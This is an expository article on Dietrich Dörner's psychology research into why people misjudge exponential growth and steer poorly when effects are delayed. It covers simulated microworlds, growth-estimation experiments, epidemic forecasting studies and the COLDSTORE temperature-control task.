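# Dietrich Dörner on the misjudgment of exponential growth and time delays

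## Dörner's research and why he thinks time is hard to grasp

Dietrich Dörner, born in Berlin in 1938, is a German psychologist who studies how people think and act in complicated, partly hidden and constantly changing situations. He is an emeritus professor at the University of Bamberg and received the Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz Prize, the highest honour in German research, in 1986. His best-known book came out in German in 1989 and in English, as *The Logic of Failure*, in 1996. Its publisher, Hachette Book Group, says it is about patterns of thought that suited an older, simpler world and prove disastrous in a complex one. One chapter, "Time Sequences", covers processes that unfold over time. Dörner argues that people tend to project growth in a straight line when it is speeding up, and that they control events poorly when the effects of their actions are delayed.

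### The microworld method

Decisions of this kind are hard to observe where they happen. In a Berlin lecture, *Denken und Handeln in Unbestimmtheit und Komplexität* (1983), Dörner reviewed the ways of studying them with some irony. He said that politicians and managers do not much like having a psychologist watch them, and that their biographies have gaps or distort the facts. Readers' letters to newspapers, he added, mainly show that the writers think they could do better if someone let them. Dörner instead built computer scenarios, put people in charge of them, and recorded what they asked, considered and decided.

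Much later, Dörner and C. Dominik Güss, a psychologist at the University of North Florida, also gave a methodological reason for working this way. In *Human error in complex problem solving and dynamic decision making* (2022), they point out that an investigator who works backwards from a disaster such as Chernobyl already knows the outcome. This makes the fatal mistake look easy to spot, yet two investigators may still blame different things. In the laboratory, the researcher watches the decisions before anyone knows the outcome.

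Psychologists use the term "microworld" for a computer-simulated situation, such as a town or a tribe, that a participant runs while researchers record the decisions. Dörner's book opens with two microworlds: Tanaland, a region in Africa, and Lohhausen, a small Central European town where the participant is mayor. A third, MORO, shows especially well how time contributes to the problem.

In MORO the participant plays a development aid assistant who spends 20 simulated years with the Moros, a semi-nomadic tribe of about 500 people at the southern edge of the Sahel. The tribe lives on millet and cattle, and famine is not rare. In the classic version the participant sits at a desk with a map and three pages of instructions, while an experimenter operates the computer. The participant can ask about 45 variables, among them the size of the herd, the millet harvest, rainfall and the groundwater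 level. The program allows 25 actions, such as drilling wells, setting up a field hospital, or buying and selling cattle, but the participant gets no list and has to think of them unaided. The money available is a loan, so the tribe also has to earn something.

One team that Dörner and Güss observed read in the instructions that the Moros had too little water and too many tsetse flies, which endanger the cattle. Without further discussion, the team drilled deep wells and hired a company to spray insecticide. The herd grew, but it then needed more grass, ate the pasture bare and destroyed vegetation that could not recover. Heavy use of wells also lowers the groundwater. Both disasters build up over years in which the participant sees mostly good news. In MORO, the delay between drilling a well and seeing its effects is much shorter for the benefit than for the damage.

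*notes on the logic of failure* (2016), a set of reader's notes on Dörner's book, suggests treating the town and country simulations as exploratory evidence about real decisions, since the experimenters seem to have a lot of room to influence which behaviour succeeds. MORO gives this objection some support. Its program contains no tourism, so if a participant proposes developing it, the experimenter rejects the idea with a plausible excuse. The notes rate Dörner's experiments as better controlled when people forecast or control one simple system whose behaviour the researcher has defined exactly.

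### Space and time

According to the table of contents of the German edition, *Die Logik des Misslingens*, the chapter on time begins with a section called "Raum und Zeit" ("Space and Time"). Roughly, the contrast is that someone looking at a room or a map can see the whole arrangement at once and look again to check a detail, whereas only the present state of a sequence of events is visible at any moment. Later states do not exist yet, and earlier ones survive in memory or records, where somebody has to compare them to see the pattern.

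According to the 2016 notes, people are therefore much better with spatial relationships than with temporal ones. This shows when they attend to the current state of a system and lose sight of its trajectory. One MORO team discussed whether to extend the tribe's crop and pasture land, checked the figures, found that the existing land fed the cattle, and dropped the subject. The team was right about that year but had not considered that the herd might grow.

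The participants made a subtler mistake with the tsetse flies. One team sprayed insecticide, and the fly count went from about 30,000 to 30,500 in a year. The team concluded that the spraying did nothing and stopped it. The fly population then rose, with catastrophic consequences for the cattle. The team had compared two points in time, but it needed to compare the second count with what the count would have been without insecticide.

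In *The Logic of Failure* (2018), a review of Dörner's book on the blog Potions for Muggles, a chemistry teacher remarks that graphs get around part of the difficulty of grasping time by showing it as space. This turns something dynamic into something static that is easier to take in. The remark is the teacher's own, not a finding of Dörner's, and the teacher doubts that most students understand a logarithmic axis even when they can draw the graph.

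### The arithmetic of growth

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per period. If a quantity starts at N0 and grows at a rate r per period, its size after t periods is

N(t) = N0(1 + r)^t

The percentage stays the same, but it applies to an ever larger base, so the absolute increase keeps rising. The doubling time, meaning the time the quantity takes to double, follows from the formula. Setting N(t) equal to 2N0 gives (1 + r)^t = 2, and taking logarithms on both sides gives

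doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + r)

At 6% a year, the doubling time is 0.693 / 0.0583, or about 11.9 years. It does not depend on the starting amount, so going from 100 to 200 takes as long as going from 800 to 1,600.

Linear extrapolation is forecasting by adding the same amount in every future period. Suppose something stands at 100 and grows by 6 in the first year. A forecaster who expects another 6 every year and one who expects another 6% every year agree exactly about that first year, and then part company:

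| Year | Growth of 6% a year | Adding 6 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 12 | 201 | 172 |
| 24 | 405 | 244 |
| 36 | 815 | 316 |
| 48 | about 1,640 | 388 |

After two years the straight line is off by 0.36, which hardly anyone would notice. After 48 years it is too low by a factor of more than four. A forecast revised halfway through is still far too low. The quantity grows by about 23 in year 24, and a forecaster who adds 23 a year from then on arrives at about 955 for year 48.

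The lily pond is the standard illustration of exponential growth, and lily pads appear in the title of the section after "Space and Time" in Dörner's book. A patch of water lilies doubles in area every day and fills its pond on day 30. It covers half the pond on day 29, a quarter on day 28 and about 3% on day 25, so an observer on day 25 sees almost entirely open water even though the pond will be full five days later.

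The formula stops working once the pond is full, since it gives two ponds full of lilies on day 31. Real growth usually slows as it nears some limit. Growth that starts out nearly exponential and then flattens is called S-shaped. So a person can go wrong either by missing the acceleration or by assuming that it will last.

Dörner calls the habit behind such forecasts *Momentanextrapolation*, extrapolation from the moment. In *Störungen und Fehler beim Denken und Problemlösen*, a German survey of errors in problem solving, the psychologist Harald Schaub quotes the definition from Dörner's 1989 book. According to this definition, people take a trend that happens to stand out now and continue it more or less linearly, without any change of direction. It therefore covers missed turning points as well as missed acceleration.

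Another MORO team knew that growth works in percentages but still misjudged how many cattle it needed. It reasoned that 1,000 animals would be enough, because cattle multiply by 25% a year and the tribe slaughtered only 150 of the 250 that would be added. The team sold the rest of the herd, which brought in good money at first. But a herd of young animals does not multiply by 25%, sleeping sickness killed some of the cattle, and the growing tribe ate more beef each year. The herd shrank steeply, and the team had to spend heavily to buy it back up to the necessary number of about 2,800. Its calculation would have been right if the growth rate were constant, but in MORO, as in most real systems, the rate depends on other variables.

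### Dörner's explanation of the errors

Dörner's explanation in the 1983 lecture started from the limits of memory. He argued that people store connected information admirably well over the long term, but can take in and correctly process only a little new information in a given time, because short-term memory is slow and small. A fast-changing system strains short-term memory, since even to notice that growth is accelerating, a person has to hold three readings in mind, work out two increases and compare them. A microworld has dozens of variables to track this way, so people are tempted to save effort. Schaub quotes Dörner as saying that one way to do this is to trace everything back to a single central variable, which reduces analysis now and information gathering and planning later.

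A second cause is that people focus on present problems. In another passage that Schaub quotes, Dörner writes that people suffer from the problems they have, not from the ones they don't have. Their forecasts also center on whatever currently annoys, alarms or pleases them. This focus makes it hard to recognize the importance of a process that doubles at regular intervals, because for most of its history it is too small to bother anyone.

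Dörner and Güss give an example from WINFIRE, a microworld where the participant commands fire engines and helicopters that protect towns and forest. A session lasts about 15 minutes. Fires break out at unknown times and places, and the wind changes. At the start the screen shows forest, villages and lakes but no flames, and one participant said, "There is no fire, so I can wait!" This was a mistake because the units are slow and a fire spreads while they are on their way, so it makes sense to distribute them near the villages beforehand. Participants had already seen this in a practice round.

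Seventy-five German and Austrian managers took part in the 2022 study during training programmes, working in teams on MORO, on a simulated chocolate company, or on both. The other participants were students. 535 of them, from Brazil, Germany, India, the Philippines and the United States, worked individually on WINFIRE, and another 114, from Germany and the United States, worked on MORO. Dörner and Güss drew up a list of 24 errors from these sessions, with one example of each. They compare their approach to an ethnographer's and say the study does not describe which errors are more frequent in which situations or groups. They call the remark about waiting for a fire common but give no count, so the study does not show how many of the 535 students waited.

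The third cause is the wish to protect one's feeling of competence. Thinking about problems that have not yet arisen means asking whether one could cope with them, and a person who avoids the thought feels better for the moment. Dörner's 1983 lecture contains an early version of this idea. He assumed that "emergency reactions" such as aggression, flight and giving up become more likely as people lose faith in their chances, and he wrote the probability as 1 − ef, where ef is a person's own estimate of how effective he or she will be. People who feel helpless also spend less time playing through actions in their heads before taking them, and they choose the first option that looks usable. Planning ahead is among the first things they give up. Dörner had programmed a computer with the theory and found its behaviour lifelike, but he said it was an open question whether the model could predict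 what any actual person would do.

By 2022 Dörner and Güss had made this third cause the main one, concluding that the errors come mainly from motivational and emotional processes and *not* from cognitive limitations. This is a considerable shift from the earlier lecture, which began with the capacity of short-term memory. The evidence for their conclusion is thin. They inferred people's motives from watching them play, often hedging with "probably" or "could be", and did not measure anyone's feeling of competence. A participant who has not worked out how long a fire engine takes to arrive behaves just like one who is protecting a fragile self-image. Experiments on estimating growth are a better place to look for a purely cognitive error, because participants in them are not trying to save a village.

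Training experiments bear on the same dispute, because if people merely lacked the right concepts, teaching them those concepts should help. According to the 2018 review, Dörner's book describes a test of this with the town simulation. One group learned about systems, positive and negative feedback and critical variables, another learned a decision procedure, and a control group received some vague instruction in creative thinking. The first two groups found their training moderately helpful, but all three performed equally well. Dörner commented that the participants had gained "verbal intelligence", meaning that they could talk about the problems better but did not handle them any better. However, Dörner and Güss also cite a more recent experiment by Yanixa Hermida and Güss, in which brief training that explained a list of typical errors improved results in both WINFIRE and the chocolate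 company.

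## How people underestimate exponential growth, in experiments and epidemics

Two sections of Dörner's chapter on time, "Lily pads, grains of rice, and AIDS" and "Laypeople and experts", deal with estimates of growth. In an estimation task, the researcher describes a process that follows a fixed rule, and the participant predicts a later value instead of running a simulated town or tribe. Arithmetic supplies the correct answer. The 2016 reader's notes, *notes on the logic of failure*, give none of Dörner's questions, estimates or correct values. They say that the analysis came after the fact and that it would be interesting to see whether anyone has repeated the experiments at scale. Other researchers had started using such tasks more than a decade before the book came out, and they returned to them during the COVID-19 pandemic.

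### Estimates before the pandemic

The Dutch psychologist Willem Wagenaar and his colleague Sabato Sagaria published *Misperception of exponential growth* in 1975. Its main result, according to the legal scholars Teichman and Zamir (2022), was that 90% of the participants estimated less than half the correct answer, and two-thirds estimated less than a tenth of it. Researchers now use the term exponential growth bias for the tendency to underestimate exponential growth when judging it intuitively.

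Errors of this size are easy to make. Suppose an index of pollution multiplies by about 2.7 every year and has stood at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years. Someone who adds the latest increase, 93, in each of the next five years arrives at 613, but the correct value is about 22,000. Someone who estimates 2,200 has allowed for a good deal of acceleration and is still too low by a factor of ten.

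Wagenaar and Sagaria described the error with a formula, which the Swiss researchers Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, set out as

b(t) = ακ(1 + ρ)^(βt)

Here b(t) is what the person believes the quantity will be after t periods, κ is the starting amount and ρ is the true growth rate. For someone without bias, α and β both equal 1. When β is below 1, the person expects slower growth than will really occur. For example, at β = 0.5 and α = 1, they expect the quantity to take 30 days to reach the level it will really reach in 15. The economists Matthew Levy and Joshua Tasoff proposed a different formula, a weighted average of the correct exponential curve and a straight line. Both are "as-if" models, which predict people's answers but are not meant to describe how they think.

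In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar compared how people predict exponential growth from rising and falling numbers. As a population grows, the land per person shrinks, so either kind of series can describe the same process. In the numerical experiment, one group saw figures for 1971 to 1975 and predicted the value for 1980, while another predicted when the series would reach a certain level. The error was considerably smaller with falling series, and about a quarter of the subjects in the numerical conditions then gave correct answers.

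In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, Wagenaar and Timmers also varied how many readings of the same process people saw. If people fitted the simplest polynomial through the points, more readings should have led to higher forecasts, but they did not improve the forecasts. Timmers and Wagenaar had suggested instead that people guess a growth factor from a few differences near the start of the series, which are the smallest differences in a rising series and the largest in a falling one. This differs slightly from the error Dörner calls *Momentanextrapolation*, in which people continue the trend that stands out at the moment.

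Expertise seems to protect people from this bias less than one might hope. Summarizing older research, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) say in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* that the bias persists when people are paid for correct answers, and among those with more mathematical training or experience of growth processes. Those who know least about exponential growth are especially confident in their forecasts.

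### A small number of AIDS cases

The grains of rice in Dörner's heading come from an old legend. In a 2007 review, James Sogi lists its king among the book's cautionary examples. The inventor of chess asks the king for one grain on the first square of the board, then twice as many on each square as on the one before. The first 32 squares take about 4.3 billion grains, or roughly 100 tonnes, which a king could supply. The remaining 32 squares take 4.3 billion times as much.

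The same arithmetic mattered for AIDS. Before the book appeared, Dörner wrote a working paper, *Zeitabläufe, AIDS und Kognition* (1986), and then a chapter about a computer model of the epidemic, *Ein Simulationsprogramm für die Ausbreitung von AIDS* (1988). Early on, West Germany had few cases. Comparing a small total with the totals for familiar diseases is reassuring, but it leaves out how fast the small total is growing. Norbert Schmacke's *AIDS*, a German essay from the mid-1980s, gives a doubling time of six to ten months for the number of people with the full disease.

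Take an imaginary country with 300 cases, and let the total go on doubling at either end of that range:

| Time from now | Doubling every 10 months | Doubling every 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 300 |
| 1 year | 689 | 1,200 |
| 5 years | 19,200 | 307,200 |
| 15 years | 79 million | 322 billion |

In a population of 60 million, 300 cases are one person in 200,000. The figure would be just as low if the disease had stopped spreading, so an observer cannot tell from it alone whether the disease will keep spreading. Two totals with their dates would be much more useful. Even then, the count of AIDS patients is out of date, because the disease appears years after infection.

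Schonger and Sele describe the misconception that exponential growth is always very fast. In absolute numbers it starts slowly, so a person who expects a rapid rise may look at a few dozen new cases and conclude that the growth is of some other, harmless kind.

### S-shaped growth and the opposite error

The last row of the table is absurd, since its larger number is about 40 times the world's current population and its smaller one is close to the population of Germany. At the time, Schmacke called projections beyond the year 2000 senseless speculation, but he expected exponential growth to continue in the years immediately ahead and thought this a real reason for worry.

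A text on MIT OpenCourseWare explains S-shaped growth with a couple who breed rabbits and cannot carry enough water for all of them. More rabbits die as the population grows, until deaths match births and the number stops rising. The simplest mathematical version, the logistic model, replaces the constant growth rate r with

r(1 − N/K)

where N is the present size and K the limit. When N is 1% of K, growth still runs at 99% of its original rate. At half the limit it runs at half the rate, and at the limit it stops.

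Early data can show quite well how fast something is growing, but they contain almost no information about where it will stop. At 300 cases, an epidemic that will level off at 100,000 looks practically the same as one that will level off at 10 million. The limit also moves during an epidemic, since people change their behaviour and some groups run a much higher risk than others.

A later German edition of Dörner's book has a section called "Verfrühte Entwarnung?" ("Premature all-clear?") directly after the one on AIDS. According to the table of contents, it takes up about 17 pages and is the longest in the chapter. It is hard to judge during an epidemic whether an all-clear is premature, because growth can slow down without ending. Suppose cases double from 1,000 to 2,000 in half a year, and the doubling time then lengthens to a year. The next half-year brings 828 new cases, fewer than the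 1,000 before, and the epidemic seems to be subsiding. But growth is still exponential, only at a lower rate, and the two half-years after that bring 1,172 and 1,657 new cases.

The opposite error is to project exponential growth too far ahead. *Aids geht alle an*, a German retrospective, finds that many press reports of the time, and assessments by virologists and other experts, look strongly dramatised today. Even then, critics complained that the media were stirring up fear of the disease and of the minorities associated with it. The retrospective also warns against judging too easily in hindsight, since the disease was new, there was no treatment, and experts disagreed about how many people it would affect. A forecast that turns out too high is also weak evidence of bad judgment if it led people to take precautions, so it is hard to tell which AIDS forecasters misunderstood growth and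 which gave warnings that worked.

### COVID-19 and the objection from ignorance

In the second half of March 2020, when infections in the United States were rising particularly fast, Lammers and colleagues ran three online studies with American participants. In the first, people guessed the total number of US coronavirus cases on each of the past five days, from 17 to 21 March. They underestimated the growth over this period by 45.7% on average. Their figures were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so the average curve was almost straight. Conservatives showed this pattern more strongly than liberals. They also overestimated the early numbers more, so they were not simply playing down the number of infections.

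The participants may just not have known the figures. Someone with a vague idea of the total will name similar numbers for every day, which makes the early guesses too high and the late ones too low. Ignorance would therefore produce the same flattened curve as exponential growth bias, and the political difference could come from which news people followed.

In the next study, half the participants read a short warning that many people wrongly imagine a steady increase, and that US cases were doubling every three days. Their guesses about the past week then followed the real curve more closely, though still imperfectly, and they supported social distancing more than the control group did (p = 0.019). But the warning contained both a fact about the disease and a lesson about growth. Either could have helped, so the study does not settle the matter.

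The third study is much better evidence of a bias, because its two groups had the same facts, so ignorance of the disease cannot explain the difference between them. All participants read the current number of infections and were told that it doubled every three days. They then had to predict the number 15 days ahead, which is five doublings, or 32 times the starting figure. One group answered directly. The other first estimated the number for days 3, 6, 9 and 12, and its final estimates were 173% higher, or about 2.7 times as high. This group also gave more support to social distancing and a lockdown (p = 0.024), and a statistical analysis linked this support to the higher estimates.

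It is less clear how much the correction matters in practice. Lammers and colleagues report significance levels for the effects on support but not the size of those effects. They also measured opinions right after the exercise and did not track what people did in the following weeks.

Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar (2020), in *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures*, dealt with ignorance in another way. They recruited people in 43 countries and showed them three weekly case totals from Germany, the United States, France or Spain without naming the country. Participants predicted the totals for the next two weeks and could earn a bonus for coming within 5%. The table gives averages over the four countries:

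| | Actual cases | Median prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Early phase, week 4 | 1,540 | 521 |
| Early phase, week 5 | 9,189 | 1,081 |
| Later phase, week 4 | 17,450 | 9,500 |
| Later phase, week 5 | 55,934 | 18,000 |

In the early phase, the actual number rose sixfold between weeks 4 and 5, while the median prediction only doubled. The predictions curved upwards, but not nearly enough. The task did not require participants to remember any news, but three totals do not determine the next two, and a participant who expected the unnamed country to close its schools might reasonably have predicted slower growth.

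Participants in countries that already had 1,000 or more cases made flatter predictions than those in countries with few cases. This result doesn't fit well with the idea that people underestimated growth only because they lacked experience of the disease. Lammers and colleagues had suggested the opposite, that living through rapid growth makes people more likely to understand it, citing earlier research from Israel during the high inflation of the early 1980s. But the comparison between countries was not an experiment, and people in the harder-hit countries may have differed in other ways.

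Optimism could also contribute to underestimation. *Exponential Growth Bias in the Prediction of COVID-19 Spread and Economic Expectation* (2020) reports that people with a stronger bias were more optimistic about the economy and their own finances, and invested more in a risky asset. Low forecasts may lead to optimism or result from it, and a correlation cannot separate the two. The step-by-step result is harder to explain by optimism, since Lammers and colleagues assigned people to the groups at random.

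### Growth rates and doubling times

The most detailed test of how people misjudge exponential growth comes from Switzerland. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (Schonger and Sele, 2020) reports an online experiment with 459 students outside science and technology, held on 25 and 26 March 2020. In the scenario, a country has 974 cases of an infectious disease. Cases grow by 26% a day, but measures such as hand-washing and social distancing would cut this to 9%. Students estimated the outcome with and without the measures, and how much the measures would achieve. They received a flat fee and were asked not to use a calculator.

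The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of four versions. Some read growth rates, and others read the equivalent doubling times of three and eight days. Some estimated the number of cases after 30 days, and others the number of days until the country reached a million cases. The percentages in the table are the students who erred in the direction of the bias, by underestimating the growth or the benefit of slowing it:

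| Question | Correct answer | Median with growth rate | Median with doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after 30 days, fast growth | about 1 million | 15,000 (90%) | 256,000 (67%) |
| Cases after 30 days, slow growth | about 13,000 | 5,000 (65%) | 15,000 (41%) |
| Cases avoided | about 985,000 | 8,600 (94%) | 82,000 (87%) |
| Days to 1 million, fast growth | 30 | 30 (42%) | 30 (21%) |
| Days to 1 million, slow growth | 80 | 90 (54%) | 80 (28%) |
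| Days gained | 50 | 60 (44%) | 50 (36%) |

The median answer of 15,000 is far below a million but above the 8,571 that a straight line would give. It corresponds to growth of about 9.5% a day instead of 26%, or to β = 0.39 in Wagenaar and Sagaria's formula with α set to 1.

Doubling times make the calculation easier. Thirty days contain ten doublings of three days each, and doubling a number ten times multiplies it by 1,024. To get the same result from a daily growth rate of 26%, a student would have to raise 1.26 to the thirtieth power mentally. Some of the error with growth rates therefore probably comes from difficult arithmetic rather than a misunderstanding of growth. But two-thirds of the students given doubling times still guessed too low on the fast epidemic, although they only had to double a number ten times.

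Students answered the questions about days surprisingly well. If they really believed in growth of 9.5% a day, they should have said that a million cases were 76 days away. The median answer was 30, which is right. A month is a natural guess, but the medians of 80 and 50 were also right when growth was given as doubling times. The size of people's errors depends on what they are asked to estimate, so they do not seem to apply one wrong growth curve to every question.

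Students found it harder to judge the effect of slowing growth than to judge growth itself. The number of cases avoided is the number under fast growth minus the number under slow growth, so a consistent student's answer should equal the difference between their estimates of those two outcomes. In their 2021 analysis of the same data, Schonger and Sele found that among students who met this question first, the answers came to only 0.37 of that difference when the question used growth rates and 0.14 when it used doubling times. Students who had already estimated both outcomes did much better, at 0.69 and 0.81. Many people apparently do not think to estimate the two outcomes separately, but decisions about an epidemic usually require comparing them.

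Knowing about the bias did not protect the students from it. Of those who estimated cases, 83% of the growth-rate group and 91% of the doubling-time group thought that most other participants had guessed too low. Schonger and Sele recommend describing growth by its doubling time rather than its rate. Dividing 72 by the daily growth rate in percent gives the approximate doubling time, which is 72 / 9 = 8 days for the slower epidemic and 72 / 26 = 2.8 days for the faster one.

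Other ways of presenting growth have had mixed results. Banerjee and colleagues found that plain numbers reduced the bias more than an ordinary graph. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* reports an experiment with 122 participants during the pandemic. They underestimated growth most when the graph had a linear scale and the epidemic was further advanced. With a logarithmic scale, where every doubling takes up the same distance, their predictions were close to correct in some conditions.

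Research on epidemics is still small and uneven. For *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, a plan for a systematic review, Berg, Lungu and colleagues (2022) searched five databases and found 11 eligible studies. They considered the studies' methods and outcome measures too different to combine the results statistically. The studies by Lammers, by Banerjee and by Schonger and Sele all took place in March 2020, so their agreement is not evidence that the error is the same size in calmer times.

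People's estimates of exponential growth may be too low partly because they guess too low even when adding up equal amounts. In research on pension saving, Timmons and McGowan (2024) describe a systematic tendency to underestimate such simple accumulation. An experiment could measure this effect by giving a comparison group a quantity that rises by the same amount each day. Neither Lammers and colleagues nor Schonger and Sele included such a group, so their figures may overstate how much of the error comes from missing the acceleration.

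## How people steer systems that respond late

A participant who ruins a simulated town may have misjudged growth, overlooked a delay, lost track of the variables or pursued the wrong goal. Lohhausen, the town in Dörner's book, has more than 2,000 connected variables. Buchner (1995), in *Basic Topics and Approaches to the Study of Complex Problem Solving*, considers this far too many for anyone to take in, even in eight two-hour sessions. The experimenters also deliberately kept the goal vague, telling participants only to make sure the town prospered.

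This makes it hard to trace a good or bad result to its cause. Self-confident participants did better in Lohhausen, which seems to support Dörner's emphasis on the feeling of competence. But the researchers measured self-confidence after the simulation, and success may well have raised it. The psychologist Joachim Funke found that another questionnaire from the study correlated much more strongly with performance when people filled it in after the simulation than before it. Participants also had to get all their information by questioning an experimenter, and Buchner points out that this may explain why self-confidence mattered.

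Funke (2001), in *Dynamic systems as tools for analysing human judgement*, extends the objection to the whole field. Simulations differ so much that a finding may come from what the experimenter varied or from a peculiarity of the program. Funke would build them from a common mathematical form, such as linear equations, so that researchers know exactly what they are changing. Even then, the story around the equations matters. Buchner describes an experiment in which some people controlled a machine with dials and gauges and others controlled a cherry tree that needed water, light and warmth, with the same equations behind both. People learned how the machine worked but nothing about the tree, presumably because they held on to what they already believed about trees.

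Dörner argued in 1989 that standard statistical tools such as analysis of variance are of little use for understanding how people behave in complex systems. But by then he had helped to study a system small enough that much of this objection did not apply.

### The cold store

*Heurismen beim Umgang mit einem "einfachen" dynamischen System* (Reichert-Lieberknecht and Dörner, 1987) is about the rules of thumb people use to control a "simple" dynamic system. The system, COLDSTORE (*Kühlhaus* in German), is a simulated cold store with one control and one target. The work appeared in a journal in 1988, and later researchers cite it as Reichert and Dörner.

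The participant plays the manager of a supermarket with a cold store full of perishable goods. The automatic device that normally holds the temperature at 4 °C has broken down, so the manager has to control the temperature by hand. Smith, Hermida and Güss (2022), in *Oh no, the forest is burning!*, describe a version with a thermometer and a control wheel whose scale runs from 0 to 200. In each eight-second cycle, the participant can read the temperature and turn the wheel or leave it alone. After 100 cycles, or about 13 minutes, the program adds up how far the temperature was from the target, so a lower total is better.

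Nobody tells the participants what temperature a given setting produces, and the relationship is not linear. The temperature also changes when nobody touches the wheel. Above all, it responds to a new setting only after a delay. Participants have to work this out from the thermometer, although Smith and colleagues let theirs practise for three minutes first.

Many real tasks have this structure. In *Transfer beim Umgang mit einem einfachen dynamischen System*, Andresen and Schmid mention doctors who adjust blood pressure with a drug or blood sugar with insulin, and central banks that steer the economy with an interest rate.

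### How delay leads to oversteering

Oversteering means correcting again before the earlier correction has taken effect, so that the system overshoots its target. The following example illustrates it with a rule much simpler than COLDSTORE's own equation. Let e(t) be the number of degrees by which a cold store is too warm at step t. At every step the operator reads the thermometer and orders a correction equal to a fraction k of the error, but the order waits three steps before it is carried out. The error then follows

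e(t+1) = e(t) − k·e(t−3)

Suppose the store is 8 degrees too warm at step 0 and at every step before that, and the operator corrects half the error each time, so that k = 0.5. From step 0 onwards, the error runs

8, 4, 0, −4, −8, −10, −10, −8, −4, 1, 6, 10, 12

The operator has already ordered 4 degrees of cooling three times, but at step 0 the thermometer still shows no improvement, and the operator orders another 4 degrees. These orders total 16 degrees, twice what the store needs. At step 2 the temperature is exactly right and the operator orders nothing, but 10 degrees of cooling are still on the way. The operator then warms the store for too long in the same way, and the swings grow.

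Correcting half the error at each step works well when the store responds at once, since the error then runs 8, 4, 2, 1. With the delay, a smaller correction works better. At k = 0.1, the error falls to 4.8 after four steps and 1.1 after twelve, and the temperature never passes the target. When k is between about 0.11 and 0.44, the temperature overshoots but eventually settles, and at higher values the swings grow. An operator who knew the delay could do even better by ordering all 8 degrees at once and then waiting four steps. The operator would have to remember which orders had not yet taken effect, since the thermometer does not show them.

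Dörner's group explained the participants' behaviour in a way close to this example. According to Holt and Osman's *Approaches to Cognitive Modeling in Dynamic Systems Control* (2017), Reichert and Dörner's computer model starts with a rule that makes the correction proportional to the error. When the rule fails, the model changes it slightly and applies it again, which reproduces how participants gradually learn to control the store.

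Dörner and Güss describe an overshoot with much worse consequences. Before the Chernobyl accident in 1986, the operators needed to reduce the reactor to about 25% of capacity for some tests. They controlled it by hand instead of automatically, and unintentionally brought it below 10%, where it was highly unstable. This looks like oversteering, but Dörner and Güss do not say how slowly the reactor responded, so the operators may have made some other mistake.

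### "23 is a good number"

One section of Dörner's book is headed "23 ist eine gute Zahl!" ("23 is a good number!"), which refers to the beliefs that participants formed about particular settings of the control. A delay makes such beliefs, which sound like superstition, easy to acquire. Suppose a participant sets the wheel to 60, then 40, then 23, and the temperature starts moving towards 4 °C only after the last change. It may be responding to the 60 or the 40, but the wheel is now at 23, so the participant remembers 23 as a good setting and returns to it later, when it may do harm.

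Holt and Osman discuss a theory that helps explain this, in which people store each situation with what they did and how it turned out, then repeat what worked when a similar situation comes up. In a simulated sugar factory, most participants could not describe how the system worked, yet they controlled it better than chance, and a computer model that learns in this way closely matches their behaviour. But this kind of learning depends on immediate feedback. When the result arrives several steps late, people attribute it to the wrong action, and more practice can strengthen the wrong belief.

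### What happened when others repeated the experiment

In the original study, only about 20% of participants coped adequately with COLDSTORE. Güss and Dörner repeated the experiment in Brazil, Germany, India, the Philippines and the United States for *Cultural differences in dynamic decision-making strategies in a non-linear, time-delayed task* (2011). As they expected, the same proportion succeeded.

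Participants handled the temperature control in four ways. "Adaptors" watched the temperature, waited before intervening, and then adjusted gradually in both directions. "Cautious" participants made small changes continually and didn't notice the delay. "Changers" began with very high and very low settings, switched to a calmer approach about halfway through, and usually ran out of time. "Oscillators" pushed the control from one extreme to the other throughout. Adaptors did best and oscillators did worst.

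The ranking is less informative than it looks because adaptors are successful partly by definition. *Dynamic decision-making of airline pilots in low-fidelity simulation* (2020) describes an adaptor, one of the four types, as someone who reaches the target temperature in roughly the first third of the exercise and keeps it there.

Counting how often people turn the wheel avoids this problem. Güss and Tuason (2009), in *Fire and Ice*, did so in the same five countries with a sample of 535 students, although some of the data were incomplete:

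| Country | Average number of wheel adjustments | Average total deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 64 | 396 |
| United States | 70 | 507 |
| Brazil | 82 | 667 |
| Philippines | 85 | 675 |
| India | 87 | 728 |

The average over all students was 594, or almost 6 degrees per cycle over 100 cycles, which is a lot for a store that should be at 4 °C. Students who adjusted the wheel more often controlled the temperature worse, and the same pattern held between countries. The number of adjustments, computer experience and intelligence together accounted for about 41% of the differences in performance. Intelligence had no direct effect on performance in this model.

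These figures fit the idea that people oversteer, but they don't prove it. Someone whose store is far too warm has more reason to turn the wheel than someone whose store is at 4 °C, so poor control may lead to frequent adjustments as well as result from them. An experiment could separate these two effects by making some participants wait several cycles between adjustments.

Güss and Dörner predicted that German and US students would act as adaptors more often, and Brazilian, Indian and Filipino students as oscillators, because of differences in the pace of life and attitudes to time. The prediction held after they controlled for age, gender, computer experience and intelligence. But students in these countries differ in many other ways, so the result is weak evidence that attitudes to time are the reason. The two papers and the 247 recordings of people thinking aloud that Smith and colleagues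 analysed all appear to draw on the same sessions, so they amount to one large repetition of COLDSTORE rather than three independent ones.

The 2020 study tested airline pilots, who deal with delayed responses at work, during their regular training. Almost 30% were adaptors and about 35% were cautious, but the cautious pilots were less successful at reaching the target. More experienced pilots differed from the least experienced in strategy and performance. The proportion of adaptors is higher than the original 20%, but the comparison is rough because the pilots pressed arrows on a screen instead of turning a wheel, and being an adaptor is not quite the same as coping adequately.

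COLDSTORE removes most of the complications of a simulated town, but besides the delay, the temperature responds in a non-linear way and participants have to discover how the control works. All the students in the five countries had the same instructions and conditions, so their results do not show how many would have succeeded if the temperature had responded at once. The delay probably accounts for much of the trouble, since it strongly affects even the simple example above, but its exact share is unclear.

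### Whether a graph helps

If people steer badly because they cannot see the past, a graph of past temperatures should help. Andresen and Schmid suggest it might do so either by keeping earlier readings on the screen, so that people don't have to remember them, or by making the pattern easier to recognise, so that people can develop a better strategy. Either explanation would lead us to expect better control with a graph, so comparing people with and without one cannot decide between them.

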